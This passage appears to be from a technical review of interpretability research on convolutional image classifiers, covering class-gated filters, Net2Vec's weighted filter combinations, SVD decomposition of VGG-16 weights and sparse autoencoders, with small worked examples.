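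One experiment tested whether the CIFAR-10 ResNet20, which has 64 filters in its last convolutional layer, needed its class-specific filters. Removing the filters whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5 left the network unable to recognise planes. The ordinary ResNet20 still recognised planes after the removal of the 10% of filters that were most active for them. Removing the filters for two classes at once gave a similar result.

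The comparison favours the gated network, because high activation is an imperfect guide to a filter's importance. Ranking filters by how much removing them harms performance, as Bau and colleagues did for ski resorts, might also have found a small group that the ordinary ResNet20 needed to recognise planes. With gates, however, the groups are known from training, so no search is needed.

More specialised filters also located objects better, and their maps covered less of the surroundings. In a ResNet152 trained on six kinds of animal, the region that each of these filters marked in cat photographs overlapped the cat with an average IoU of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for filters from ordinary training.

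### When specialisation costs accuracy

Rewarding class selectivity lowered accuracy in all of Leavitt and Morcos's networks, but the gated ResNet20 did not lose accuracy on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in every convolutional layer, while Liang's gates act only on the last one, close to the class scores. Edges and colours help to recognise nearly every class, so a first-layer filter that responded to only one class would be of little use. With Liang's gates, filters in the earlier layers can still respond to several classes.

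Ranadive and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 support this explanation, since selective filters mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers. But the methods also differ in strength, because the gates apply in only some passes and let classes share filters, while the selectivity reward applies at every step. Using the same reward on the last layer alone would show how much the location matters.

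Gating a late layer still reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 1.9 percentage points, perhaps partly because there were too few filters per class. The average gate in ResNet18 was 0.0016, which across 512 filters amounts to about 0.8 of a filter per class, compared with 6.4 per class for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. VGG-16 also has 512 filters at conv5_3 and 1,000 classes, so the same shortage would arise there. Its large fully connected layers might compensate, or they might undo the specialisation by mixing the filters' outputs again.

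The evidence on deliberately misleading images is also mixed. In Liang and colleagues' tests on ResNet20, one attack's success rate fell from 14% to 2% and another's from 15% to 2%. In Zhang and colleagues' bird classifiers, the interpretable VGG-16 was slightly easier to fool than the original, though the difference was small compared with the variation between images. The two studies used different attacks and training methods, so their results do not show that specialisation has a general effect on robustness.

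### Net2Vec: weighing several filters at once

Retraining cannot explain a network that is already in use. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, left the network unchanged and looked for the combination of filters that best matches each concept. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things to recognise in photographs, so at least some concepts must depend on combinations of filters.

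Like Network Dissection, Net2Vec first marks the positions where a filter reaches its strongest 0.5% of activations. It then gives each filter k a weight w_k for the concept, and adds up the weights of the filters marked at a position:

M = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1(A_k > T_k) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A_k is the filter's activation, T_k is its threshold, and the function 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if M is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero.

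Suppose filter 1 responds to wheels and to the legs of cows, and filter 2 responds to cows' legs and fur. With weights of 2 and −3, they form a wheel detector:

| | Wheel | Cow's leg | Other fur | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 above its threshold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter 2 above its threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 × filter 1 − 3 × filter 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| M | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
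| Marked as wheel | yes | no | no | no |

If wheels and legs cover equal areas, filter 1 alone has an IoU of 0.5 for wheels, while the combination has an IoU of 1. Filter 2 is essential to the combination because it rules out the legs, but a search for filters that respond to wheels would miss it.

Fong and Vedaldi learned such weights for 682 of Broden's concepts, using one set of images for training and another for testing. They also learned similar weights for 1,189 concepts to judge whether an image contained the concept at all. Their main network was AlexNet trained on ImageNet. On average, combinations of filters did better than the best single filter in both tasks, from the first layer onward. For some colours, they did up to four times as well.

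Combinations are expected to fit better, because a single filter is a combination in which all other weights are zero, so the number of filters needed is more informative. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, performance at outlining concepts peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at judging whether a concept was present peaked at about 50 filters for most categories and about 15 for scenes.

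These results suggest that an object concept in that layer is spread unevenly across multiple filters. Fong and Vedaldi also found that the same filter often contributes to several concepts, so filters are shared between concepts as well as between classes. The filter counts above are for AlexNet and may not hold for conv5_3 of VGG-16, which they also examined and which has twice as many filters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the 16-filter version as a baseline for object concepts.

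Net2Vec needs labelled examples of each concept, so it cannot find one that is missing from Broden. It also shows only that a combination of filters contains information about wheels. The network's later layers might combine the filters differently or not use that information.

### Decomposing VGG-16's weights

Combinations can also come from the network's weights, without a list of concepts. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, applied singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for breaking a matrix into simpler parts, to VGG-16. They wrote all the weights of each filter in one row. A layer such as conv5_1 then becomes a matrix W with 512 rows and 4,608 columns. If p is a patch of the layer's input, also written as a list of numbers, the outputs before the bias and the ReLU are

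W p = Σ_i s_i (v_i · p) u_i

Each v_i is a pattern in the input, u_i is the corresponding combination of filters, and s_i is the strength of the connection. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so they do not overlap as filters can.

For example, two filters might have weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). Separately, one responds more strongly to the first input and the other to the second. Leaving out a scaling factor, the SVD gives a pattern (1, 1) with strength 3 and a pattern (1, −1) with strength 1. The pair therefore responds mostly to what the two inputs have in common and only weakly to their difference.

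Praggastis and colleagues measured how strongly photographs of each class activated these patterns, then grouped classes that shared them. They also generated images that maximised the response to a pattern and looked for photographs that activated it strongly. In conv5_1 of the ImageNet VGG-16, they showed a pattern shared by two photographs of dogs. In conv3_3 of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the images generated for patterns linked to animals had softer edges than those for patterns linked to vehicles.

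Several classes still shared many of the patterns, so the decomposition reorganises the entanglement but does not remove it. Praggastis and colleagues use this sharing to arrange the patterns in a hierarchy, from those common to many classes to those strong in only one. This is sensible, but they present only examples and do not test whether people find the patterns easier to understand than single filters.

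There is some reason to doubt that people would. The rotation test on AlexNet suggests that single filters have a special role, which may be partly because the ReLU acts on each filter separately. SVD describes only the calculation before the ReLU, and its combinations, though not random, may not be the ones the next layer uses. Praggastis and colleagues argue that the strongest patterns are the most likely to survive the ReLU, so they concentrate on those.

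### Sparse autoencoders

SVD gives conv5_3 at most 512 patterns, as many as it has filters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* summarises the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents more features than it has filters. This could work if only a few features occur at once. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations, is meant to recover these features. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input.

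A common version, described in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), calculates

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) ), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of filter activations at one position and z is the list of features. The encoder W_enc calculates the features, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder W_dec rebuilds the activations. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant b to make the rebuilt activations x̂ as close to x as possible.

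Take two filters and three features, with k = 1 and b = 0. Feature A activates the filters in the proportions (1, 0), feature B in the proportions (0, 1) and feature C in the proportions (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same numbers as the decoder, the calculation is:

| Activations of filters 1 and 2 | A | B | C | Kept | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | A = 6 | 6, 0 |
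| 0, 8 | 0 | 8 | 6.4 | B = 8 | 0, 8 |
| 6, 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 | C = 10 | 6, 8 |

Each filter responds to two features, but the autoencoder separates all three. This separation relies on A and B rarely occurring together. If they occurred together with strengths of 6 and 8, the activations would be the same as in the last row, and the autoencoder would wrongly detect C.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had filters, and used a penalty on feature activations instead of TopK. Earlier researchers had found a family of filters in this network that detect curves at different angles, but some angles had no filter. Autoencoder features detected curves at several of those missing angles.

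The autoencoder also separated some filters with mixed responses. One filter responded to curves in two very different directions, and the autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each direction and a third feature that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the double response was a mixture and not a feature in its own right.

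Gorton examined images from the whole range of a feature's activations, not just the strongest. But Gorton calls the paper a very early report and does not measure how often the features are clearer than filters. All five layers are also too early in the network to provide much evidence about classes.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach to later layers of InceptionV1, where it investigates whether the parallel branches of the Inception modules specialise in different features. VGG-16 has no branches, so this question has no direct counterpart there.

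*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how well features match single classes in a ResNet-18 trained without labels on 100 ImageNet classes. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 16 active at a time. Each feature's score was its precision for the most common class among the images that activated it most. Giving more weight during training to activations that already had a clear meaning raised this score.

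The more extensive evidence comes from vision transformers. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters and a separate group of sixteen people from outside the field judged features and single units from each layer without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features clearly easier to interpret in every layer. In a test on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, small sets of features also accounted for 94.1% of a transformer's class score, compared with 61.4% for small sets of units, averaged over sets of different sizes. This result makes it less likely that the features are merely convenient descriptions.

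*VisualScratchpad* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the image part of CLIP, also a transformer, and reports that early layers represent colours and textures, while later layers represent objects and then whole scenes. Sparse autoencoders may help less in convolutional networks, because convolutional filters tend to be less polysemantic than single units in vision transformers.

A search of the literature from 2024 to 2026 found no sparse autoencoder trained on VGG-16. The nearest equivalent may be *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, whose experiments include the ImageNet VGG-16. For each concept, its method learns one direction for detecting the concept in a layer's activations and another for how the concept contributes to them. These directions correspond roughly to an autoencoder's encoder and decoder.

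An autoencoder on conv5_3 with eight features per filter would have 4,096 features, enough in principle for every ImageNet class to have several. It is an open question whether any would be class-specific, since features for fur or wheels might respond to many classes even if each had a single clear meaning.
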